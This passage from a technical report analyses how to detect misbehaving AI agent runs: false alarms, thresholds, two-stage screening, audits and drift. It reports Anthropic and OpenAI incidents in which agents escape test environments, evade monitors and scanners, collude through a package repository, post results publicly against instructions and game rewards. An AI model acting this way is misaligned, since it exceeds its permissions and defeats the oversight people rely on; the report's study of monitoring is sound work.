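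Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms even if there was time to check them all. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He took these to indicate that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. By that standard, even the 47% precision in the table is too low. A reviewer whose whole job is to read flagged runs might tolerate more false alarms than a plant operator who is interrupted by them, but that would need to be tested.

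In an Anthropic experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which supports Axelsson's worry. The block rate of Anthropic's automatic classifier did not fall in longer sessions. The software site Hyrax reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People may read more carefully when they see fewer, more important items, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

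Axelsson also compared published test results with the false alarm rate he thought necessary. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often, while the best detectors of known attack patterns came close to his target. This is discouraging for anomaly detection, but he had only one study of anomaly detectors, and the detectors of known patterns caught far fewer attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

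Rarity also makes the unflagged runs look reassuring. In the first row of the table, 99.999% of them are acceptable. A high figure is no evidence that a detector works, because a program that never raised an alarm would reach 99.99%.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low false-positive rates because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.01% make up only one ten-thousandth of that range.

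Suppose detector A scores 90 of the 100 bad runs higher than any acceptable run and scatters the other ten at random among the acceptable ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Detector B places all 100 bad runs just below the top 5% of acceptable runs, so its AUROC is also 0.95. A reviewer who starts at the top of A's list reads 90 bad runs in a row, while one who starts at the top of B's list reads about 50,000 acceptable runs before reaching the first bad one.

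Few published tests cover false-positive rates this low. The network that Belenky and colleagues trained with the agents' reasoning caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, a million runs with 100 hacks would produce 83 real alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Confirming a low rate also takes a large test. By the 3/p rule, a developer needs about 30,000 acceptable runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

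### How common serious faults are

All these calculations depend on the base rate, which few people have measured in ordinary use. Transluce is among those who have, and it reported rates of 1.8% for severe overselling and 1.9% for severe evasion of monitoring in the public part of its 8,600 transcripts.

The researchers used a separate rubric for each behaviour. A language model, Claude Fable, expanded a short description and some annotated examples into a step-by-step procedure, which the researchers edited. They tried the rubrics on 100 random transcripts, read cases that the judge model called severe and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe verdict, and the researchers revised the rubrics after studying the disagreements. The final judge was Claude Opus 5. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour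 was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a project's shared main branch. The judge had to treat doubtful cases as not severe.

Most of this effort went into preventing false positives, which matter a great deal when the measured rate is near 2%. If the judge flags a share m of all sessions, the true base rate is

b = (m − f) ÷ (d − f).

Suppose the judge flags 1.9% of sessions (m = 1.9%) and detects 80% of the unacceptable ones. The true rate of unacceptable sessions is then 2.4% if the judge never flags an acceptable session, but 1.1% if it wrongly flags one acceptable session in 100.

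The rates also depend heavily on who uses the agent. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could break. A session without any review process can't contain evasion. A company therefore has to estimate its own base rate rather than use the 2%.

The first detector in the table catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. At a base rate of 1.9%, its precision would be about 64%. If it searched 481 million transcripts for the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents, it would raise about six real alarms and 4.8 million false ones.

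### From reviewer hours to a threshold

The billing company can set its threshold by working backwards from the time its reviewers have:

1. Count the reviewing hours. Five reviewers who each read for six hours a day provide 30 hours.
2. Set some aside for random runs. Six hours are enough for 36 runs at ten minutes each.
3. Divide the remaining hours by the time per alarm. At 20 minutes each, because an alarm usually takes longer to settle than an ordinary run, 24 hours are enough for 72 alarms.
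4. Divide by the number of runs. The company can afford to flag 72 of its 3,000 daily runs, or 2.4%.
5. Find the score that 2.4% of recent runs exceeded and use it as the threshold. This step needs no labels.

If 30 of the day's runs are bad and the detector catches 18 of them at this threshold, the reviewers get 18 real alarms and 54 false ones, which is a tolerable precision of 25%. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, only about one of the roughly 500 alarms they get each week is real, and they would probably stop reading closely long before they reached it.

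The reviewing hours therefore limit the number of alarms, but the best number may be lower. To check, the reviewers can record how many alarms are real at each level of the ranking. Suppose the 24 highest-scoring alarms of a typical day include 12 bad runs, the next 24 include four and the last 24 include two. In the last group, 8% of the runs are bad, compared with 1% of random runs, so the group is worth reading. If the two rates were the same, the company should raise the threshold and read more random runs instead.

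The random runs are a safeguard against faults that the detector can't detect, including any that are already common in its reference. At 36 a day, reviewers read 300 in just over eight working days, enough for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 1% of runs. The same runs help estimate how much the detector misses. Reserving a fifth of the hours is an arbitrary choice, and a company with a new and untested detector should probably reserve more.

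False alarms also deserve some of the reviewers' time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing them as closely as correct alarms. If 40 of the 54 daily false alarms come from one unfamiliar debugging tool, adding approved runs that use this tool to the reference might save more than 13 hours a day.

### A fixed threshold or a ranked queue

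A fixed threshold produces 72 alarms a day only while the agents' work stays the same. On the day when 300 harmless runs add new currencies, it might produce about 365, which would take more than 120 hours to review. With a ranked queue, reviewers start at the highest score and stop when their time runs out, so their workload is constant. But the currency runs might fill all 72 places on that day, and reviewers would still read 72 runs on a day without any bad ones.

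A ranked queue can also hide a sudden change. If a new version of the agent edits tests in 200 runs, the reviewers still read 72 alarms and may not realise how many similar runs are further down the queue. With a fixed threshold, the jump in alarms would warn them. The company can review a ranked queue and count the runs that score above a fixed threshold. It can also group similar runs and read a few from each group, so the 300 currency runs take up three or four places instead of 72.

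Neither method accounts for how much damage a run could do. The mistakes in Anthropic's internal incident log include uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and deleting remote copies of code after misreading an instruction. In a later study, Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. An easily reversed change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

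The billing company could rank runs by multiplying the probability that each is bad by such a grade. A run with a 5% chance of level-7 harm (0.35) would rank above one with a 30% chance of level-1 harm (0.30). The company would first have to use the recorded outcomes of past alarms to convert anomaly scores into probabilities. The scale is also crude, because leaking all the source code is probably much more than ten times as bad as a level-1 mistake.

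Several alarms from one source can be much stronger evidence than a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It analyses policies that specify a waiting time. More evidence may arrive during the wait. Suppose that one training task in 10,000 makes agents cheat on every attempt, and that the detector catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one attempt at a task triggers an alarm, the chance that the task is faulty is 0.9%. If two out of two attempts do, the chance is 45%, and if three out of three do, it is 99%.

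The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a harmless oddity in a task could trigger a false alarm on every attempt. Grouping alarms by source is still sensible, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same evaluation.

### Screening in two stages

A second screen can remove many false alarms before they reach people. Suppose the developer with 1,000,000 runs passes the 10,089 runs flagged in the first row of the table to a slower, more careful model, which also catches 90% of the bad runs it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. People then receive 81 bad runs and 100 acceptable ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to 45%.

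The developer misses nine more bad runs, because 90% of 90% is 81%. If the reviewers also recognise only 90% of the bad runs they read, the developer finds 73% of all bad runs.

The second model may do worse on flagged runs than on ordinary ones, because acceptable runs that triggered the first detector may also trigger the second. If it clears only 90% of these acceptable runs, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is 7.5%. A looser first threshold reduces the misses but gives the second model more to read. If the first stage catches 99 bad runs and flags 10% of the acceptable ones, 89 bad runs reach people, but the second model has to read about 100,000 runs. Unless the second model also passes on a smaller share of the acceptable runs, people receive ten times as many false alarms as before.

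Anthropic has measured this trade-off in the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises the results:

| Test cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

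The second stage reduced about 850 false alarms to 40 but more than doubled the miss rate on real cases. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. This tradeoff is reasonable for a tool that interrupts people's work with each false alarm, but it would be much less attractive in a search for a few catastrophic runs.

The false-positive rate of 0.4% is per tool call. If errors are independent, a harmless run with 264 calls has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, so sending every run with a blocked action to a reviewer would be impractical for long runs.

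Claude Code instead asks the user after three blocks in a row. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, independent errors would produce three in a row only about once in 16 million actions. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents and found that the classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% of those by an internal research model. If blocks were independent, three in a row would take an average of about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. The real waits could be shorter, since an agent may retry a similar action after a block, which tends to cluster the blocks. Even so, the rule avoids false alarms well but is poor at catching an agent whose harmful actions mostly look permitted.

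### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for very large screening efforts.

| | Anthropic's first search | Anthropic's second search | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 141,006 evaluation runs | About 481 million transcripts | Tens of millions of internal coding runs |
| Reported intermediate stage | None | 9.2 million transcripts | None |
| Result | Three incidents in six runs | The same three and one more, in seven runs | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the top level |

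On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had reached the internet during its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

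In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic's staff found the transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A better threshold would not have helped, because the search never examined these transcripts. The overall detection rate is therefore the share of runs covered multiplied by the detection rate of each stage. A search that covers 95% of the runs and passes them through two screens and a reviewer, each with a detection rate of 90%, finds 69% of the bad runs.

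The second search was much broader. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 1.9% of the transcripts. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which was evidence that there were not many more. Anthropic already knew about all four, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the large search was needed to find them.

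That evidence is useful but limited. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 5% of the time, and Anthropic designed this search knowing what the four looked like. Anthropic also doesn't say how many transcripts Claude passed on to people. If Claude had wrongly escalated 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

Anthropic also has a routine two-stage monitor for its internal agents, meant mainly to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It sends about 50 runs a week to researchers. Anthropic tested it on three of the incidents and found that it would have flagged two and probably missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of that run's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning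 that the internet was simulated. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Belenky and colleagues found the opposite. Their detector became much worse when they removed the agents' reasoning. A developer could score each run with and without the reasoning and flag it if either score is high. That would catch more bad runs but also raise more false alarms, so both thresholds would have to be higher to fit the same reviewing hours.

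### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's figures, published in March 2026, come from five months of continuous monitoring. A model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time of the report) reads each agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and tool calls. If "tens of millions" of runs means 30 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 runs, or about seven a day. The behaviours it found included encoding commands to get around monitors and calling other copies of the agent to bypass restrictions. OpenAI said it had not found any sabotage or scheming.

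At seven alerts a day, reviewers can read every one carefully. But neither the low number nor the absence of top-level alerts shows how many bad runs the monitor missed. If the monitor caught every run of top-level severity, zero alerts in 30 million runs would mean, with 95% confidence, that such runs occur less than once in ten million. If it caught only one in 100, the upper limit would be one in 100,000, or 300 runs over the five months. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, which is reassuring, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice.

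The monitor also misses some traffic. It covers 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups. If 0.1% of runs also went unmonitored, that would be about 30,000 runs, or 30 for every alert that people reviewed. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, four months after the report, were taking part in a security evaluation. The attack therefore doesn't show that the monitor for coding agents failed, but a clean record in coding is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

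All these figures come from judges or searches for specified signs, not from anomaly detectors. Anthropic searched for internet access and for harmful use of it, and OpenAI's monitor looks for signs of misalignment. Neither Anthropic search would have found the billing agent that changed an expected value in a test, because the agent never needed the internet.

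## Testing a detector and keeping it valid

To find out how many bad runs its detector misses, the billing company needs a test set of runs that people have already labelled as bad or acceptable.

The people who label the runs shouldn't see the detector's scores. An engineer who knows that a run scored high will search it harder for a fault, which will make the detector look better than it is. People should also check labels from language models, because the models that labelled Hua and colleagues' office tasks missed most of the violations in a human-checked sample.

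The developers also have to keep the test cases separate from those they used to build the detector. Many datasets use the same prompt for a hack and an honest answer, so a random split can put one in training and the other in the test. Quan and colleagues prevented this by comparing digital fingerprints of the prompts. They also held out whole sources, training a detector on some datasets and testing it on another. Training raised the average AUROC on five of six held-out sources, which is encouraging, but different sources can contain the same kinds of hack, such as hard-coded answers.

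To estimate how the detector would do on an unknown fault, the company has to hold out every example of one kind of fault, such as skipped tests. It can then choose its embedding model and threshold using the other faults, and test the detector on the held-out examples. An anomaly detector needs this check even if it learns only from accepted runs, because its developers usually make these choices with known faults in mind. The result will probably still be optimistic, since someone had to think of skipped tests to include them.

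The test should also cover new tasks and new agent models, and include both acceptable and bad runs. Quan and colleagues' four strongest judges were less accurate on long tool-use runs than on the other sources, mainly because they missed more hacks. Their detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these runs, a difference that a single score for all the sources hides.

The company should also measure detection at a threshold that produces no more alarms than it can review. At the same threshold of 50 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of acceptable items and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. On 3,000 acceptable runs, Gemini's rate would produce 66 false alarms and GPT-5 Nano's about 1,060. The billing company can review 72 alarms a day, so it should find the threshold that flags 2.4% of its ordinary runs and report the detection rate at that threshold.

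Testing a detector on more bad runs gives a more precise estimate of its detection rate. If it catches 16 of 20 bad runs, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%. Polynomaly, with 74 policies spread over five tasks, was too small to separate similar detectors.

A test result also applies only to the log format used in the test. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the transcripts, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, while Qwen Flash's fell from 97.7% to 95.0%.

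### Natural, planted and constructed cases

*Natural* test cases are bad runs from ordinary work. They are realistic, but they include only faults that somebody or something noticed, so obvious ones are probably overrepresented. They are also scarce, so *Aligning Autoresearch* added 128 runs with inserted hacks to its 41 natural ones.

*Planted* cases are faults that testers put into real material, either by changing a step in an accepted run or by adding a bad run to a day's ordinary ones. The testers know where each fault is and can vary its type and position. But as with TrajAD, the detector may only be recognising the style of the model that wrote the inserted steps. A simple control is to have the same model insert harmless steps into other runs. If the detector flags those just as often, it is detecting insertions rather than faults.

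*Constructed* cases are whole runs made for the test, for example by telling a model to sabotage its task. They can cover dangers that haven't happened yet, although a model told to sabotage its task may do it more obviously than one that does so uninstructed.

In its April 2026 alignment risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested a judge on several kinds of material. An early version gave its verdict immediately, and a later one reasoned first. The table shows how much each version flagged.

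| Material | Kind | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal transcripts with reckless or risky actions | Natural | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | Constructed | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Constructed | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Unlabelled | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better on the constructed cases but not on the natural ones, though seven cases are too few to draw a conclusion. It also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic, and a judge can catch more bad runs by flagging more of everything. A fair comparison would set both versions to flag the same share of ordinary traffic. The last row is still useful because, if nearly all ordinary traffic is acceptable, the share flagged is close to the false-positive rate and can be measured without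 labels.

Testers should also break down results by kind of fault. A separate judge that Anthropic uses during training reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. The hacks it missed included some in which the model completed only the graded part of a task, which can look a lot like honest work.

Tests based on past incidents mostly show whether a known problem is fixed. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents, but it built those monitors after finding the first three incidents. It also says that it had not anticipated these incidents in its pre-release tests, which now cover them.

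### Auditing the runs that raised no alarm

A test set contains only faults that people knew about or imagined. To look for others, reviewers can read a random sample of the runs that the detector didn't flag. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% (3/300) of unflagged runs are bad. Among 1,000,000 unflagged runs, there could still be about 10,000 misses.

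If the detector had caught 90 bad runs, its true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. To show that it catches at least half of the bad runs, reviewers would need evidence that it missed no more than 90. They would have to read about 33,000 runs without finding a bad one, which would take about 5,600 hours at ten minutes per run. An audit of 300 runs can rule out a very common blind spot, but it is almost no use for rare faults.

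Reviewers can learn more by reading extra runs that scored just below the threshold, as long as they keep those results separate from the results for lower-scoring runs. Suppose they find six bad runs in a random 300 of the 20,000 just below the threshold and none in a random 300 of the remaining 980,000. The first sample gives an estimate of 400 misses, so the company could catch about 400 more bad runs by accepting 20,000 more alarms. The second sample is still consistent with up to about 9,800 misses. If the reviewers combined the samples, six bad runs in 600 would give an estimate of 10,000 misses, which is 25 times the estimate from the separate samples.

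It also helps to mix some planted cases into the audit without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers recognise only half of the planted faults, a clean audit is much weaker evidence that the other cases are free of faults.

Anthropic's April update describes something like an audit. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and other important settings. They chose a "substantial minority" of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that don't depend on a model's scores, and they found few important misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts they read. If they spent ten of those hours on randomly sampled transcripts, at ten minutes each, they read 60, and even if none of those 60 contained a miss, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%.

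### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses what AI companies publish about offline monitoring of their own agents. In offline monitoring, a model reviews transcripts after the agents have acted and sends suspicious ones to people. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything on this, and it concludes that outsiders can't judge from their figures how well the monitoring works.

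According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, constructed transcripts of harmful actions. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI cites the fact that its monitor caught every run that employees had reported, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

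A monitor can flag every bad run that employees reported and still miss most of the others. Suppose 1,000 runs are bad, 50 of them obviously so, and employees report 40 of the obvious ones. If the monitor catches all 50 obvious cases but only 95 of the other 950, its detection rate is 14.5%. The 40 reports are not a random sample of all bad runs, and faults that are hard for people to notice may be hard for the monitor too. If the reports were a random sample, catching all 40 would put the detection rate above about 93% with 95% confidence.

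GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

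Anthropic has published some of the information specified in the first recommendation. In April, two monitors covered most of its internal users. The first read only what the agents wrote. Among outputs with extended reasoning, it checked all those from the most common agent software and 5% of the others that showed signs of tool use. The second also read the prompts. It checked everything the first one flagged, 25% of the exchanges in which the most common agents took consequential actions, and 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. At 0.2% per exchange, the second monitor has a 4% chance of sampling any part of a 20-exchange run that the first one didn't flag, and a 41% chance for a run of 264. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled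 at 0.2%. It also describes agents that ran entirely outside the monitoring and deleted many computing jobs, which Anthropic discovered because the jobs were gone.

Anthropic's April update contains a small exception to GovAI's criticism about later filters. Anthropic reports that it added five transcripts from its internal exercise to a day's traffic and that the second stage passed on four. This is the right kind of test, but with five cases the 95% interval for the share passed on runs from 28% to 99%. The second stage discards 95% of what the first stage flags. It also failed to pass on two real incidents, both flagged by the first stage, in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many computing jobs.

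The third rate matters because reviewers make mistakes even when the monitor is right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments (tasks together with the systems that score them) as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. As for the fourth, Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later.

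### When normal behaviour changes

A detector can get worse without anyone changing it. If the company switches to a new agent model that writes extra tests before every repair, or gives its agents a new debugging tool, ordinary runs will differ from the 500 approved ones and false alarms will rise.

The company could let the detector automatically replace its reference with the latest unflagged runs. This would reduce the false alarms, but the detector could then miss a slow decline. Suppose agents improperly edit tests in 1% of runs, the share grows by a fifth each month, and the detector raises an alarm when the share is at least double the share in its reference. If the reference is always the previous month, the ratio stays at 1.2 and the detector never raises an alarm, even when the share reaches 8.9% after a year. If the reference stays fixed, the detector raises an alarm after four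 months, when the share passes 2%.

It is safer to release the reference in versions, like software. Each version is a fixed set of runs, with a record of the agents, tools and tasks that produced them and the people who approved them. Before switching to a new version, the company reruns its test set to check that the detector still catches the same faults. It also keeps comparing a sample of new runs with the first version so that gradual changes remain visible. Runs added after a dismissed alarm need a second reviewer, because otherwise one reviewer's mistake can make the detector treat a fault as normal.

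Anthropic followed a similar rule for its training environments. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and required every repaired one to be recertified before reuse.

Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, can show when a detector needs attention. The company records the share of runs flagged each day and investigates if it leaves the range

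p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the usual share and n the number of runs a day. With p = 2.4% and n = 3,000, the range is about 47 to 97 alarms. The day with 365 alarms would be far outside it, but a lasting rise from 72 to 80 alarms a day would typically take about six weeks to produce a day above 97.

A cumulative sum finds small changes faster. Each day the company subtracts 76 from the number of alarms and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and investigates when the total passes 42. At 80 alarms a day the total grows by about four a day, so it passes 42 in about a week and a half. These calculations assume that runs are independent, but agent runs often come in batches of similar tasks, so the company would probably need wider limits to avoid constant investigations.

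Neither chart can show whether a change comes from worse agents or new kinds of work, so someone still has to read a few of the runs. The company should also chart the share of planted faults that the detector catches, since this can fall while the number of alarms stays the same.

A sudden drop in alarms also needs investigating, because the detector may be switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content blocked nothing in its contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the record of what the filters flagged. A later review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters were judges,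 and the chats were with people rather than autonomous agents, but any detector can fail this way. Planting one test case a day would have exposed the problem within a day.

Little published evidence shows how well monitors of AI agents keep working over time. The closest evidence is Anthropic's admission in April that it regularly changed its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on the detection rate. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had also moved one of its two monitors from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, so the April test results for that monitor describe an older version.

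### Training against the detector

The most damaging change can come from the developer's own training. Suppose an agent edits tests improperly in 10% of runs, and a detector catches the 8% in which the agent's written reasoning mentions the edit. The developer then penalises every flagged run during training until the detector flags none. The agent may have stopped making the edits in those runs, which would lower the true rate to 2%, or it may only have stopped mentioning them, which would leave the rate at 10%. The detector flags nothing in either case, so the developer can't tell which happened without auditing unflagged runs or using a second detector that had no part in the training.

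Something similar happened with a reward for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept earning that reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

Anthropic took this risk into account when it added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments in the summer of 2026. The classifier is similar to one that blocks attempts to escape from test environments. Anthropic says it modified the training version so that the model would have no incentive to evade it, but does not describe the modification. One option would be to leave flagged runs out of training, so that the model is not penalized for them. This would help only partly, because successful cheating that escapes the classifier would still earn a reward, and training would make it more common.

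Removing the cause of the cheating is better. If the agent edits tests because it has permission to, the developer can make the test files read-only or score the work with separate tests. Anthropic's April update describes removing the cause as the company's usual response to reward hacks in training. When Anthropic added environments to discourage destructive actions, it rewarded the model only for avoiding them. Also rewarding the model for finishing the task could have encouraged it to take destructive actions more covertly.

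Anthropic also keeps its main monitors out of training and compares them to a held-out test set. When a monitor finds a problem, staff build a separate small test that reproduces it, then train on a third set of data. This reduces the pressure on the monitors but doesn't remove it, because staff still act on what the monitors find. Mistakes can also break this separation. A technical error exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the scoring programs in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model.

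*Aligning Autoresearch* used a similar safeguard when an agent had to create benchmarks that were difficult for other models. The agent saw the results of two models, while a third took no part in the process. On one benchmark, which the agent created with detailed human guidance, the two visible models scored 43.5 and 51.2 and the hidden one scored 39.1, so the agent had not simply exploited weaknesses of the models it could see.

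Ordinary test results don't show how well a detector will work against deliberate evasion, and detectors have failed when people or models tried to defeat them.

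## Acting on an alarm in time

How quickly a company must act on an alarm depends mostly on whether it can undo what the agent did. If the billing agent only edited a test, a detector that flags the run the next morning is fast enough, because an engineer can restore the file before the next release. The same detector is too slow if the agent also emailed wrong invoices to 2,000 customers overnight.

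### Before an action, during a run or after it

A detector can check each action before the agent carries it out, check the run at intervals, or check it once it has ended.

| When the check happens | Delay | Computing cost | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The agent waits for every check, but a flagged action never happens | One check per action | The agent loses a step or waits for approval |
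| During the run | The agent has already taken the actions since the last check | One check per interval, each covering more of the run | The session stops until someone looks at it |
| After the run | The agent has already done everything | One check per run | Some of a reviewer's time |

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. A 0.6-second check before each action, about as long as the fastest judge took in Advani's test, would make the run 6% longer. Functional attribution, at 26 seconds per input, would make it 3.6 times as long.

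The amount of computation depends on how much each check reads. A check that reads only the next action needs little computation but has no context. If the check before each action rereads the whole run so far, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 actions over a run of n actions. For 264 actions that is 34,980, or about 132 times as many as a single reading at the end. Checking every 20 actions and once more at the end reduces the total to 2,084, or about eight times as many as a single reading. Developers can avoid some of the repeated computation by storing the monitor's intermediate results for the part it has already read.

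Human review takes much longer than any of these checks. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds will take 180 more while someone spends 30 minutes reviewing an alarm. If the alarm comes after action 84 of a 264-action run, the run ends just as the reviewer reaches a verdict. If the alarm comes at six in the evening and the reviewers return at nine the next morning, an agent on a longer job could take 5,400 actions before anyone looks.

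Pausing the agent during the review prevents those actions but wastes time if the alarm is false. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm a bad run would do during the review, and C the cost of pausing an acceptable run. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

H has to be more than three times C at the billing company's precision of 25%, and more than 99 times C if only one alarm in 100 is real. Half an hour of one agent's time is a small loss, so the company should pause any flagged run that could affect customers. C is much larger when the only way to stop one agent is to halt a training run on thousands of processors, and staff will be more reluctant to halt it.

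### A monitor for long sessions

Some harmful plans are hard to recognise from any single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one session, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task, and a security scanner blocked it. The model then got past the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner, so anyone who read the whole session could easily see the problem.

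In another case, the user told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the model also submitted them to a public software project. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The results were a harmless improvement to a training method, but if they had included a customer's private data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

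OpenAI paused access to the model. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

The user often knows things that a central reviewer doesn't, such as whether the model had permission to use a particular computer. But the user also wants the task finished, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. For serious alerts, someone with no stake in the task should probably decide as well.

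To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed what it calls a "small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. This is weak evidence because OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. Like other tests based on past incidents, the replay shows little about new kinds of failure.

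In one missed case, the model started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the task required. In another, it explored other computers, some assigned to other employees, without a good reason. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. If OpenAI rated this last case as low-severity because nothing happened, the rating reflects luck more than the monitor's performance.

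OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and the company has kept adjusting them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could also make the monitor miss more, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay test after each one.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they used an internal package repository as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and that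 about 700 of them later joined the attack. The timeline below comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
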